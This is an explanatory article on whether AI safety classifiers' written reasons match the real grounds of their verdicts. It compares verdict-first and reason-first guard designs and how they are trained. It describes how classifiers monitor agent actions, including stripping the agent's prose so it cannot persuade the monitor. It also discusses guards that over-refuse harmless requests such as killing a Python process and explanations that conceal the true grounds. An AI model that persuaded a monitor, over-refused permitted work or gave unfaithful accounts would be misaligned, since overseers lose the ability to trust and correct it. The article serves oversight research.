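# Whether the written reasons given by AI safety classifiers match the real grounds of their decisions

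## What a safety classifier returns, and what makes its reason faithful

A safety classifier, or guard model, judges whether a text or an action breaks a safety policy. Companies that offer chatbots and other AI systems run one beside the main model, as a second check for cases where the main model's own training fails. The classifier's decision (safe or unsafe, allow or block) is its *verdict*. Many classifiers now also return a *stated reason*, a sentence or paragraph that justifies the verdict. The stated reason sometimes describes how the classifier reached its verdict, as people tend to assume, but a language model can also write a reason that fits the verdict and has little to do with what produced it. Readers can't tell the difference from the text alone.

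### Where the classifier sits and what comes out

Older classifiers gave no reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional classifier collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. *Llama Guard* (2023) turned a language model into a classifier, with a taxonomy of risks as its classes and written guidelines that define what is unsafe within each class. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content as input when it runs, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning.

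A classifier can judge the user's request before it reaches the main model, or judge the model's reply afterwards. The two jobs differ little, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses nearly identical prompt templates for them, one asking for a judgement of the last user message and the other of the last reply. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text needs its own check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes ways to hide mace from airport security in its reasoning, then refuses to explain how in its reply.

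Classifiers also check the actions of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other programs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the riskier commands of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this arrangement as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

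The simplest output is a label. In the templates mentioned above, the first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the policy categories that the text violates. A category such as "dangerous weapons" identifies a part of the policy but not any words in the request. Some classifiers add a confidence score, a number indicating how sure the classifier is, and some add free text. The guard in *Membrane* (2026) returns a decision, a brief rationale, the violated categories and a refusal message in one structured record. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) returns a category, a confidence score and, on request, an explanation.

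Most guardrails still output only a label, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). Claude Code's classifier first outputs a single yes or no, then writes out reasoning only for the actions that this first pass flags, so most of the actions it allows have no written reason to check.

Systems also differ in what they do with a guard's reason. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that trigger a fixed refusal and guards that attach the reason to the refusal. The paper's own design puts the guard's advice before the user's request and has the main model answer using both, without blocking any requests.

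### How one model writes both the label and the reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text, and starts again. The label and the reason both come out of this loop. Suppose a classifier writes the label $\ell$ first and then an explanation $e$ of $T$ tokens. For an input $x$, the probability of the whole output is

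$$p(\ell, e \mid x) = p(\ell \mid x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(e_t \mid x, \ell, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

The first factor determines the label. Each later factor is the probability of the next piece of the explanation, given the request, the label and the explanation so far. Huang and colleagues first trained their classifier, GuardAdvisor, to increase this product on example pairs of labels and explanations. Other classifiers write their reasoning first, so the label depends on that reasoning as well as the request.

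No step in this loop looks up what caused the label and copies it into the explanation. The explanation may well carry information about the causes, since it comes from the same network working on the same request. But training on example explanations rewards text that resembles those examples, and a plausible explanation for an "unsafe" label is easy to imitate. Huang and colleagues found that when the reward in a later training stage depended on matching key words, the classifier could even label a request harmful, produce an explanation that called it harmless, and still score well.

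### Four questions about the same output

A reader can ask four questions about a verdict and its reason. Is the verdict correct, meaning that it matches what the policy requires for this input? Is the reason *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader? Does the reason apply the policy correctly to what the input contains? Is the reason *faithful*, meaning that it names the *grounds*, the features of the input and the policy that caused the verdict? The answer to any one of these can be yes while the answers to the other three are no, as these invented cases show.

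| Input and verdict | Stated reason | Actual grounds | The one thing that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for pipe-bomb instructions, blocked | "The message has no capital letters." | The word "bomb" | The verdict is correct |
| Question about sharpening a kitchen knife, blocked | "The user describes a plan to stab a housemate." | The word "knife" | The reason is plausible, to a reader who has not seen the question |
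| Question about testing one's own router, blocked | "The policy allows security tests on one's own equipment, and this is one." | The word "password" | The reason applies the policy correctly |
| Cake recipe in Welsh, blocked | "The message is in Welsh." | The language | The reason is faithful |

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found guards that conclude "harmless" in their reasoning and then block, and guards that identify a harmful intent and then return "safe". The paper separately scores whether a reason applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reason, and it distinguishes both from faithfulness in the general sense. A reason could pass both checks and still not give the real grounds of the decision, if the classifier would have returned the same verdict whatever reason it wrote.

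A guard's verdicts can also become more accurate while its reasons get worse. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that judge images with text, mostly memes. On a set of memes about LGBTQ+ topics, a method that lets the model crop and inspect the image had higher accuracy than plain written reasoning (74.6% against 60.2%), but a lower score for whether the reason attributes harm correctly (65.3 against 72.7). In some cases, the model correctly called a meme harmful but named the wrong group as its victim. The scores for reasons are based on comparison with human annotations, so they measure whether the reason is right about the meme. A guard that misidentified the target and blocked the meme because of that mistake would lose points for reporting its grounds faithfully.

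### The blocked Python question

In another invented example, a user asks a chatbot "How do I kill a Python process?", an everyday question about stopping a program. A classifier blocks the question and states that it seeks to harm a living being. A rival explanation is that the word "kill" alone triggered the block, and the model added the part about a living being only to go with it.

Real systems have made this kind of mistake. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of harmless prompts that look dangerous, attributes such refusals to probable overfitting on safety-related key words. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) quotes "To kill a process" among its illustrations of the suite. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, an older chat model, refuses almost the same Python question on the grounds that it cannot help with "illegal or harmful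 activities". *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) contrasts "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?" to show why a classifier has to weigh a word in its context. The refusals are reason enough to take the key-word explanation seriously, but they came from chat models, some of them several years old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current classifier would block the question.

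The verdict in the example is wrong and the reason misdescribes the request, but the reason could still be faithful. It is faithful if the classifier blocked the request because it mistook Python for a snake, but unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, if the word "kill" alone triggered the block. Whoever repairs the classifier needs to know which happened, because misreading "Python" calls for more training examples about programming, while reacting to "kill" calls for examples of all sorts of harmless uses of the word, including killing time and killing weeds.

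### Why grounds have no answer key

Most later work takes its terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness comes close to a modern stated reason. It is a text that accompanies a model's decision, written by a component that learned from human explanations. Training pushes such a component towards plausible text, but nothing guarantees that the text is faithful. They then imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation is the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

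In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

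Reading those explanations more closely would not have exposed the problem, and this is the main difficulty with judging faithfulness. People can check a verdict by labelling the input themselves and comparing, but its grounds depend on what happened inside the model. An annotator can write down what should have mattered in a request, but not what affected the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. For the same reason, they reject human-written "correct" explanations as a standard, since these would penalise a faithful account of a wrong decision.

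Better annotation doesn't show whether a classifier's reason is faithful. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark in which three language models label each text and quote the passage that supports the label. Human experts handle the cases where no quotation can be verified. The benchmark identifies which words justify a verdict, but a classifier could quote exactly those words and have based its verdict on others.

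An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

Faithfulness can still be tested through behaviour. Matton and colleagues compare the features that an explanation implies were influential with the features that change the answer when altered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Explanations did help on average for all 18 models they studied, but 5–15% were highly misleading, meaning that all of the predictor models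 guessed wrong when given the explanation. The questions were medical, business and ethical, and were put to general-purpose models. There is less evidence for safety classifiers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* notes that developers often present a guard's reasoning as its explanation and generally do not analyse whether it is faithful.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveyed more than 110 explanation methods and concluded that the field has no agreed measure of faithfulness. A pass-or-fail test would be the wrong measure, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a determined tester will always find some input where the explanation and the computation diverge. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking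 for which tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Who relies on the reason

The blocked user is the first to act on the stated reason. If the reason is that a question about killing a Python process threatens a living being, the user may explain that a process is not alive and ask again how to kill it. If the word "kill" caused the block, the second attempt will fail too, and an appeal that answers the stated reason will miss the actual fault.

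An agent acts on reasons faster than a person does, and with less suspicion. When Claude Code's classifier denies a command, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's system stops the agent and turns to a human. A false reason can lead the agent to fix something that didn't cause the denial, and each further denial counts toward those limits.

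There is some evidence that false feedback can reduce an agent's task completion in ways that an operator watching only the safety score would miss. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests what happens when guards give an agent corrupt predictions about its actions. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the normal feedback with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49. With fully inverted predictions, the agent scored 90.1 out of 100 on safety and 13.7 on task completion.

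A reviewer uses the reason to decide whether a block should stand. Islam and Surdeanu argue that safety reviewers and auditors may need to check a blocked prompt's rationale against company policy or the law. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that a false reason can make a wrong block look well justified. Even a poor reason can have this effect, and Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes trust a decision merely because it comes with an explanation. A reviewer who can see the original request can at least notice when the reason mentions a living being that the request does not.

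An auditor has less protection, because an audit looks for patterns across thousands of verdicts. Wang, Chu and colleagues offer their classifier's reasons as an audit trail. But if a classifier blocked more messages in one dialect than in another, and its reasons cited only threats and insults, an auditor searching the reasons would find no mention of dialect, just as GPT-3.5's explanations did not mention gender.

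## Finding out whether the reason was written before or after the verdict

A language model cannot change a token it has already written, so if a classifier outputs "unsafe" and then a paragraph of explanation, the explanation had no part in producing that verdict. It is therefore worth checking first whether the reason came before or after the verdict. This is usually easy to establish, even though it is hard to establish whether the reason is faithful.

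### What each order allows the reason to do

Write $x$ for the input (the policy and the text under judgement), $v$ for the verdict and $r$ for the reason. A *reason-first* classifier produces its output as

$$p(r, v \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, r)$$

and a *verdict-first* classifier produces it as

$$p(v, r \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, v)$$

The two lines are mathematically equivalent, because you can factor a joint probability either way. They differ in which factors the model computes, and in what order. A verdict-first classifier draws $v$ from $p(v \mid x)$ before $r$ exists, so the written reason cannot affect the verdict. A reason-first classifier draws $v$ from $p(v \mid x, r)$, so a different reason could have led to a different verdict, but the classifier might also return the same verdict after any reason.

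A reason written after the verdict can still be faithful, because the model can draw on the internal results that led to the verdict while it writes the explanation. Suppose a verdict-first classifier blocks "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", and then writes "The message contains the word 'kill'." That reason matches the real ground of the decision, even though writing it had no effect on the verdict.

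*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning has *causal* faithfulness if the answer depends on the reasoning text. An explanation has *explanatory* faithfulness, the sense of "faithful" used so far, if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Only text that comes before the answer can have causal faithfulness, but text before or after it can have explanatory faithfulness.

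An explanation written after the answer can name what changed that answer or miss it, as two examples from Siegel and colleagues show. In both, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, had to pick which of two sentences violates common sense and then explain its choice. Given "Japan is the main currency used in Yen" and "Yen is the main currency used in Japan", the model picked the first. When the researchers changed the second to "Yen is the main currency silently used in Japan", the model switched to that one with 93% probability, and its explanation was that currency is not used silently. In the other example, they changed "He put a pig into the pan" to "He put a pig into the undamaged pan", and the model switched its choice to "He put stake into the pan". Its explanation raised the possibility that "stake" was a typo for "steak" but never mentioned "undamaged".

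An older design gives a stronger guarantee than either order. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a system in which one model writes an explanation and a separate model predicts the label from that explanation alone, so the last factor becomes $p(v \mid r)$, with no $x$ in it. The label then can't depend on anything the explanation leaves out. But a reader still doesn't know why the first model wrote that explanation. If the word "kill" led it to write "the user threatens a living being", the second model would block the Python question because of that sentence, but the mistake would be in the first model's explanation. The guards discussed below all have access to the original text when they produce their verdicts, so they lack even this guarantee.

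### Guards that reason first

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, built a guard that writes out its reasoning steps before labelling whether the user's request is harmful, whether the main model refused it, and whether the reply is harmful. The 8-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with about 17 for a model they trained to output only labels. *RSafe* (2025), a guard trained with reinforcement learning, also begins with a reasoning stage.

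gpt-oss-safeguard, the OpenAI classifier that takes the policy as an input, is reason-first as well. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models reason from the policy to a label, and a developer can see the full chain of thought (the working text before the answer) and set how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI applied no direct training pressure to this text, so the models did not learn to make it look good. The cost is that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that misstates the policy.

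A chain of thought that misstates the policy can still be faithful if the classifier blocked the request because it applied that mistaken version of the policy. A reviewer should prefer it to an explanation that quotes the policy correctly but leaves out the error.

A classifier that writes a chain of thought can reach its verdict before it writes the label. gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, supports structured outputs, in which the developer defines the fields of the answer. If a developer asks for a short rationale and then a label, the chain of thought may have already reached "unsafe" several hundred tokens before the rationale, which would make the rationale an explanation after the fact. The same thing can happen within the chain of thought. If its first step concludes that the request is harmful, the remaining steps are in much the same position as an explanation written after the verdict.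 Whether a reason came before the verdict therefore depends on the earliest point in the whole output at which the verdict is settled.

Writing the reason first also doesn't ensure that the verdict follows from it, as with the guards in *ConsisGuard* that concluded "harmless" and then blocked. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether GuardReasoner's reasoning matches its final prediction, and that doing so could reveal discrepancies.

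The GuardReasoner paper did test whether the model's explanations convince people. Three annotators saw the model's prediction and explanation for cases where it disagreed with a benchmark's label, and were asked to relabel those cases. The new labels raised the 8B model's average F1 (an accuracy score that counts both missed harms and false alarms) from 84.09 to 90.98. The annotators may well have been right, since safety benchmarks do contain bad labels, but the exercise measures how plausible the explanations seem. Because the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent errors, a changed label could only help its score.

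### Guards that give the verdict first

A guard's name is a poor guide to its order. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, describe their guard as a "slow thinking" one, and a reader could easily assume that it thinks and then answers. Their equations show the opposite. ThinkGuard first picks the most probable label given the input, then the violated categories given the input and the label, and then writes a critique given all of these:

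$$\hat v = \arg\max_v\, p(v \mid x), \qquad \hat c = \arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x, \hat v), \qquad \hat r = \arg\max_r\, p(r \mid x, \hat v, \hat c)$$

Here $c$ stands for the categories. Wen and colleagues trained the guard on two-round conversations, with the verdict in the first round and the critique in the second, so an operator can skip the critique to save time.

*YuFeng-XGuard* describes its model as "reasoning-centric", but the training method is "classify-then-explain". The first token names a risk category (or marks the text as safe), and the probability of that token serves as the confidence score. The model writes an explanation only if the operator lets it continue. This is a sensible design for a guard that has to answer quickly, but the explanation is a second output, which may or may not describe the reasoning behind the first token. The paper goes too far in suggesting that the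 explanation exposes that reasoning.

Both guards learned from explanations as well as labels, and some evidence suggests that this improved their verdicts. ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 over four benchmarks, against 72.3 for a version of the same base model trained only on labels. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that training a model to justify its classifications guides it towards classifications that it can justify. That could be right, because training on explanations changes the same network that produces the label. But this effect happens during training, and the guards still write each explanation after the verdict. So a gain in accuracy from learning to explain doesn't prove that a guard's explanations drive its verdicts, since ThinkGuard improved even though its explanations come too late to affect its verdicts.

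YuFeng-XGuard blocks a text only if the probability of the predicted category reaches a threshold, which the operator can set separately for each category. In the paper's experiments, the threshold was 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for replies. Suppose the first token for a reply is "Dangerous Weapons" with a probability of 0.6. The system allows the reply because 0.6 is below the threshold, but any explanation would continue from the weapons token and give reasons for blocking it.

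### Hidden reasoning with a separate explainer

A reason-first guard is slow because it has to write a few hundred tokens before every verdict, most of which nobody reads. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the reasoning without writing it out. To produce a token, a language model first computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to choose the token. REALGUARD instead feeds the hidden state back in as the next input, repeats this a few times, and then outputs its labels.

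The training starts from a finished GuardReasoner model and removes the written reasoning in stages. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ now stand for GuardReasoner's written rationales on the request, the refusal and the reply, and let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be hidden states. The reasoning that comes before the labels changes like this:

$$[c_1; c_2; c_3] \;\rightarrow\; [h_1; c_2; c_3] \;\rightarrow\; [h_1; h_2; c_3] \;\rightarrow\; [h_1; h_2; h_3]$$

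Each stage trains the model to predict the remaining rationale text and the correct labels, so the hidden states have to carry whatever is useful for those predictions. By the last stage, no written reasoning remains. In use, the model estimates the probability that its reasoning is finished after each hidden step. It stops when that probability passes 0.7, or after six steps. The 8B version takes 1.61 steps on average.

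Explanations come from a second, smaller model, the audit decoder, which runs only when someone asks for a reason. It receives the text of the exchange, a marker for which of the three questions to explain, and the classifier's hidden states. Writing $h$ for all the hidden states together and $q$ for the decoder's probabilities, the system computes

$$v \sim p(v \mid x, h), \qquad r \sim q(r \mid x, h)$$

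Neither line contains the other's output. The reason cannot affect the verdict, and the decoder does not receive the verdict either.

Liu, Li and colleagues also prevented the decoder's training from altering the classifier. Normally, when two connected networks train together, corrections for one network's errors also change the other. They blocked this, so the decoder learns to read the classifier's hidden states without changing them. This helps an auditor because the classifier was never trained to form hidden states that lead to nice explanations, and adding the decoder can't change any verdict. But the decoder is trained on rationales for the dataset's label, even when the classifier would have given a different one, so nothing in its training ties an explanation to the classifier's own verdict.

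The same paper timed guards of all these designs on the same footing, processing eight inputs at once:

| 8B guard | Reasoning before the verdict | Time to verdict | Extra time for an explanation | Length of the written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Written | 792 ms | None | 269 tokens |
| YuFeng-XGuard | None | 34 ms | 1,159 ms | 235 tokens |
| ThinkGuard | None | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 433 tokens |
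| REALGUARD | Hidden, 1.61 steps on average | 57 ms | 245 ms | 122 tokens |

REALGUARD is faster with no loss of accuracy. Its 8B version has a mean F1 of 84.91 across the three questions, against 83.95 for GuardReasoner. Liu, Li and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner further in two ordinary ways, once with its written reasoning and once with labels only. The 8B model scored 83.61 with written reasoning and 82.95 without it. At 3B, the labels-only version scored slightly higher, 82.98 to 82.78. These models had all learned from rationales beforehand, and models with similar averages can give different verdicts on individual requests. Still, a guard that has learned from written reasoning can apparently stop producing it with very little loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its verdicts depend mainly on the text.

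#### What the audit decoder's explanations are worth

Liu, Li and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to judge the decoder's explanations, and it rated 87.73% of those for the 8B guard acceptable. An acceptable explanation had to be broadly consistent with the exchange and give enough support for a judgement, even if it was brief or incomplete. People who checked 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with its ratings on 94.8% of them. These criteria test whether an explanation fits the exchange, but they don't test whether it gives the classifier's grounds.

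Comparing versions of the decoder is more informative than the headline figure. When the decoder had only the hidden states to work from, its score fell to 58.95% for the 8B guard and 38.13% for the 3B guard. When it had only the text of the exchange, it scored 83.75%, within four points of the full version. Most of what makes these explanations acceptable therefore comes from reading the exchange, which any competent model could do without the classifier.

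The hidden states add something, possibly information about the decision. We can't confirm this from the acceptability score, because extra information about the correct label would also raise it. A companion score measures whether the judge can recover the label from the explanation, but it compares the recovered label with the dataset's label, not the classifier's verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues state that an explanation's usefulness for review does not establish causal faithfulness.

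In one failed example, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, presumably meaning digoxin, a heart medicine that can kill in overdose, and the assistant answers that it is not. REALGUARD wrongly labels the answer harmless. The decoder then generates the explanation that the answer gives factual information without negative implications. The explanation is fluent, and a reviewer who didn't know the drug would probably accept it.

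### Training reasons written to fit a known label

A guard can write its reason before its verdict when it runs, even if it was trained on reasons written after the verdict was known. To train GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues started from existing safety datasets, which had labels but no reasoning, and asked GPT-4o to supply the reasoning for about 127,000 examples. They gave GPT-4o the user's request, the reply and the correct labels, and told it to keep its reasoning consistent with the conclusion. GPT-4o was therefore justifying labels it had been given, rather than working out for itself whether a request was harmful.

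Each training example started with a label $v$ from the dataset, and a teacher model then generated a rationale $r$ from $p(r \mid x, v)$. Liu, Gao and colleagues reversed this order, placing the rationale before the label, and trained GuardReasoner to model $p(r \mid x)\,p(v \mid x, r)$.

GuardReasoner's next training stage doesn't correct for this. The model generates several outputs for the same example, and when some have the right label and others the wrong one, training favours a correctly labelled output along with its reasoning. The choice depends only on the label, so an output with muddled reasoning still counts as good if its label is correct.

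The practice is common among these guards. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 the labels from BeaverTails, a dataset of human-labelled exchanges, and asked for critiques explaining them. REALGUARD's audit decoder learned to imitate rationales that GPT-4o wrote and Qwen3.5-27B then shortened to the sentences needed to support the known label. Qwen3.5-27B also later judged the explanations.

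*YuFeng-XGuard* describes a safer procedure for part of its data. To teach the guard to follow changing policies, its developers had a teacher model write new rules intended to preserve or reverse a given judgement. They worried that, in the same pass, the teacher would invent a response to justify a badly written rule. So they gave the teacher only the input and the new rule, without a target label, and asked for a fresh judgement with reasons. Another model then discarded the cases where the judgement didn't follow from the rule. In the main part of the training data, however, the developers had models refine the rationales to fix logical inconsistencies, which makes the text more plausible but doesn't show how any model reached its label.

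This does not prove that GuardReasoner's reasons are unfaithful, because the guard runs without the correct label and its verdict may well depend on what it has just written. But it was trained on arguments that GPT-4o wrote after being given the label, so they express no doubt and always reach that label, even where it is wrong. A reason that sounds confident and well organised is therefore no reassurance, since the guard learned to write that way in every case.

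### Whether reasons are more faithful when they come first

Siegel and colleagues tested models on a large scale with the explanation placed before the verdict and after it, and found that putting it first did not make it more faithful.

They tested 75 general-purpose models from 13 families on three sets of questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, which of five answers makes most sense, and which of two sentences violates common sense. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, filtered out the most unnatural results, and ran the model again. They evaluated 20,000 insertions for each set of questions. For each insertion, let $I = 1$ if the model's answer changes and $I = 0$ otherwise, and let $E = 1$ if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and $E = 0$ otherwise. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changed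 the answer.

The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions, $P(E = 1 \mid I = 1)$. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. So Siegel and colleagues also computed the correlation between mention ($E$) and influence ($I$), which is zero for a model that mentions everything or mentions words at random. But few random words change an answer (1.4% of them did for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the common-sense sentences), and when influential words are this rare, long explanations get a lower correlation because they mention irrelevant words. To allow for this, they asked for explanations of different lengths and compared $P(E = 1 \mid I = 1)$ with $P(E = 1 \mid I = 0)$ at each length. They combined the results into a third score, which runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1.

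Putting the explanation first did not improve faithfulness, and it typically did not improve accuracy either. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the second result may explain the first, because the models could answer these questions without working anything out beforehand and so did not need the explanation. The same is probably true of a guard that blocks an obvious request for bomb-making instructions. A guard that has to decode a disguised request, or apply a policy with several exceptions, might need its written steps, so the order could matter more there.

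The result has other limits. The scores measure explanatory faithfulness, so they don't show whether the answers depended on the explanations that preceded them. The method looks for the inserted word or a form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts an explanation as faithful even if it mentions the word only to call it irrelevant. None of the questions were about safety policies. Larger models scored as more faithful than smaller ones within each family, so guards, which developers keep small for speed, may give less faithful reasons than larger models would. That is an extrapolation from other tasks, but anyone who wants to rely on a small guard's reasons should have to show that they are faithful.

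*REALGUARD* has the closest comparison for safety classifiers. It covers both reason-first and verdict-first guards, but measures their accuracy and efficiency, not the faithfulness of their reasons. On harmful requests, the F1 scores are 80.98 for GuardReasoner-8B, 80.19 for YuFeng-XGuard and 78.81 for ThinkGuard. The guards differ in their training data, so even these small gaps can't be attributed to the order. Speed is a good reason to prefer a verdict-first guard, and no measurements show that reason-first guards give more faithful explanations.

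### How to establish the order for a given classifier

1. Start with the equations or the output template in the technical report or model card, and ignore words like "reasoning" and "thinking" in the name. If the formula for the verdict contains only the input, the guard is verdict-first. "Classify-then-explain", "on-demand explanation" and "post-hoc" mean the same thing.

2. Get the raw output, in the order in which the model generated it. A dashboard or a program that reads the output may rearrange the fields. If there is a chain of thought, include it, and look for the earliest sentence that settles the verdict.

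3. If you can run the model, limit its output to about ten tokens. ThinkGuard needs about seven tokens on average to give its verdict, and YuFeng-XGuard between one and two. GuardReasoner would return the beginning of an argument with no label.

4. If the classifier is available only as an online service that sends its output piece by piece, record when the verdict arrives and how long the reason is, over a few hundred requests. In a reason-first design, longer reasons delay the verdict. In a verdict-first design, the length of the reason makes no difference to when the verdict arrives. Don't judge by milliseconds alone, because they depend heavily on the set-up. Liu, Gao and colleagues measured 36 ms per query for GuardReasoner-8B, and Liu, Li and colleagues measured 792 ms for the same model. Their token counts, 260 and 269, nearly agree.

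5. Don't use speed to rule out hidden reasoning. REALGUARD-8B takes 57 ms to reach a verdict, and the labels-only version that Liu, Li and colleagues trained for comparison takes 68 ms. Only the documentation or the code can settle this. If a separate model writes the reasons, find out whether it receives the verdict, the hidden states or just the text.

6. Check whether something else acted first. OpenAI uses smaller and faster classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning classifier will assess, and Claude Code's classifier reasons only about commands that a quick first pass has flagged. In such a system, a reason can come before the final verdict and still come after the decision that singled out the text.

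7. Ask how the developer obtained the reasons used in training, and in particular whether the model that wrote them had the correct label.

If the classifier writes its reason before its verdict, the verdict may depend on the reason, which can be tested by editing the reason and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict comes first, editing the reason can't change it, so only changes to the input can reveal the grounds for the decision.

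## Testing whether the verdict rests on the reason

Before editing a reason, a tester can check for *decision entailment*, which means that the verdict follows from the stated reason. The check takes little effort and works on stored logs, with no access to the classifier. The tester hides the verdict, gives the reason to a person or another model, and asks whether it supports "safe", "unsafe" or neither. If the answer differs from the real verdict, something other than the written reason settled the verdict.

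### Guards that contradict their own reasons

The guards in *ConsisGuard* whose verdicts contradicted their reasons would fail this test. Wang and colleagues use "under-enforcement" for allowing content described as harmful in the guard's reason, and "over-enforcement" for blocking content described there as harmless. The paper charts both failures for three versions of a guard. Both became rarer when the guard was trained on filtered reasons, and rarer still with the paper's full method. But the chart has no counts, so readers can't tell how often the contradictions occur.

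The paper's main results are F1 scores for detecting harmful content. Where it compares versions of the guard, it adds a consistency score, which a language model assigns as judge. Write $C$ for the policy, $x$ for the text under judgement, $r$ for the reason and $v$ for the verdict. The judge $J$ scores how well the reason applies the policy (policy grounding) and how well the verdict follows from the reason (decision entailment), and a weighted average combines the two:

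$$S_{\text{pg}} = J_{\text{pg}}(C, x, r), \qquad S_{\text{de}} = J_{\text{de}}(r, v), \qquad S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

The paper gives no value for the weight $\lambda$ and doesn't name the judge. Of these three scores, its tables report only the combined one, which can hide a mismatch between the reason and the verdict. For example, if a reason applies the policy perfectly (10) but the verdict contradicts it (2), the output scores 6 with equal weights, the same as an output that scores 6 on both.

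In the first of ConsisGuard's two training steps, a teacher model (DeepSeek-R1) receives the policy, the text and the correct verdict, and writes a reason for the verdict. Examples with a high enough combined score become training data for the guard.

The second step works inside the network. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues trace which heads matter for writing the reason and which matter for producing the verdict, and add up each group's average activity into a vector, $v_R$ for the reason and $v_Y$ for the verdict. Outputs with high consistency supply reference vectors, marked with a star, and training penalises the distance from them:

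$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fc}} = \lVert v_R - v_R^* \rVert^2 + \lVert v_Y - v_Y^* \rVert^2 + \eta\,\lVert (v_Y - v_R) - (v_Y^* - v_R^*) \rVert^2$$

The last term is meant to preserve the link between reasoning and verdict. If both vectors match their references, their difference matches too, so the term only penalizes some mismatches more than others. No part of the formula tests whether a different reason would have produced a different verdict.

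These are the results for the 3B guard on requests from users:

| Version of the 3B guard | Average F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.87 | 7.45 |
| Without the filtered reasons | 74.09 | 8.53 |
| Without the alignment of heads | 80.59 | 8.20 |
| Both steps | 80.96 | 8.86 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the filtered reasons, and the alignment step mainly raises consistency. In the two middle rows, the version without alignment is 6.5 points more accurate than the one without filtered reasons but less consistent, so higher accuracy does not always bring higher consistency.

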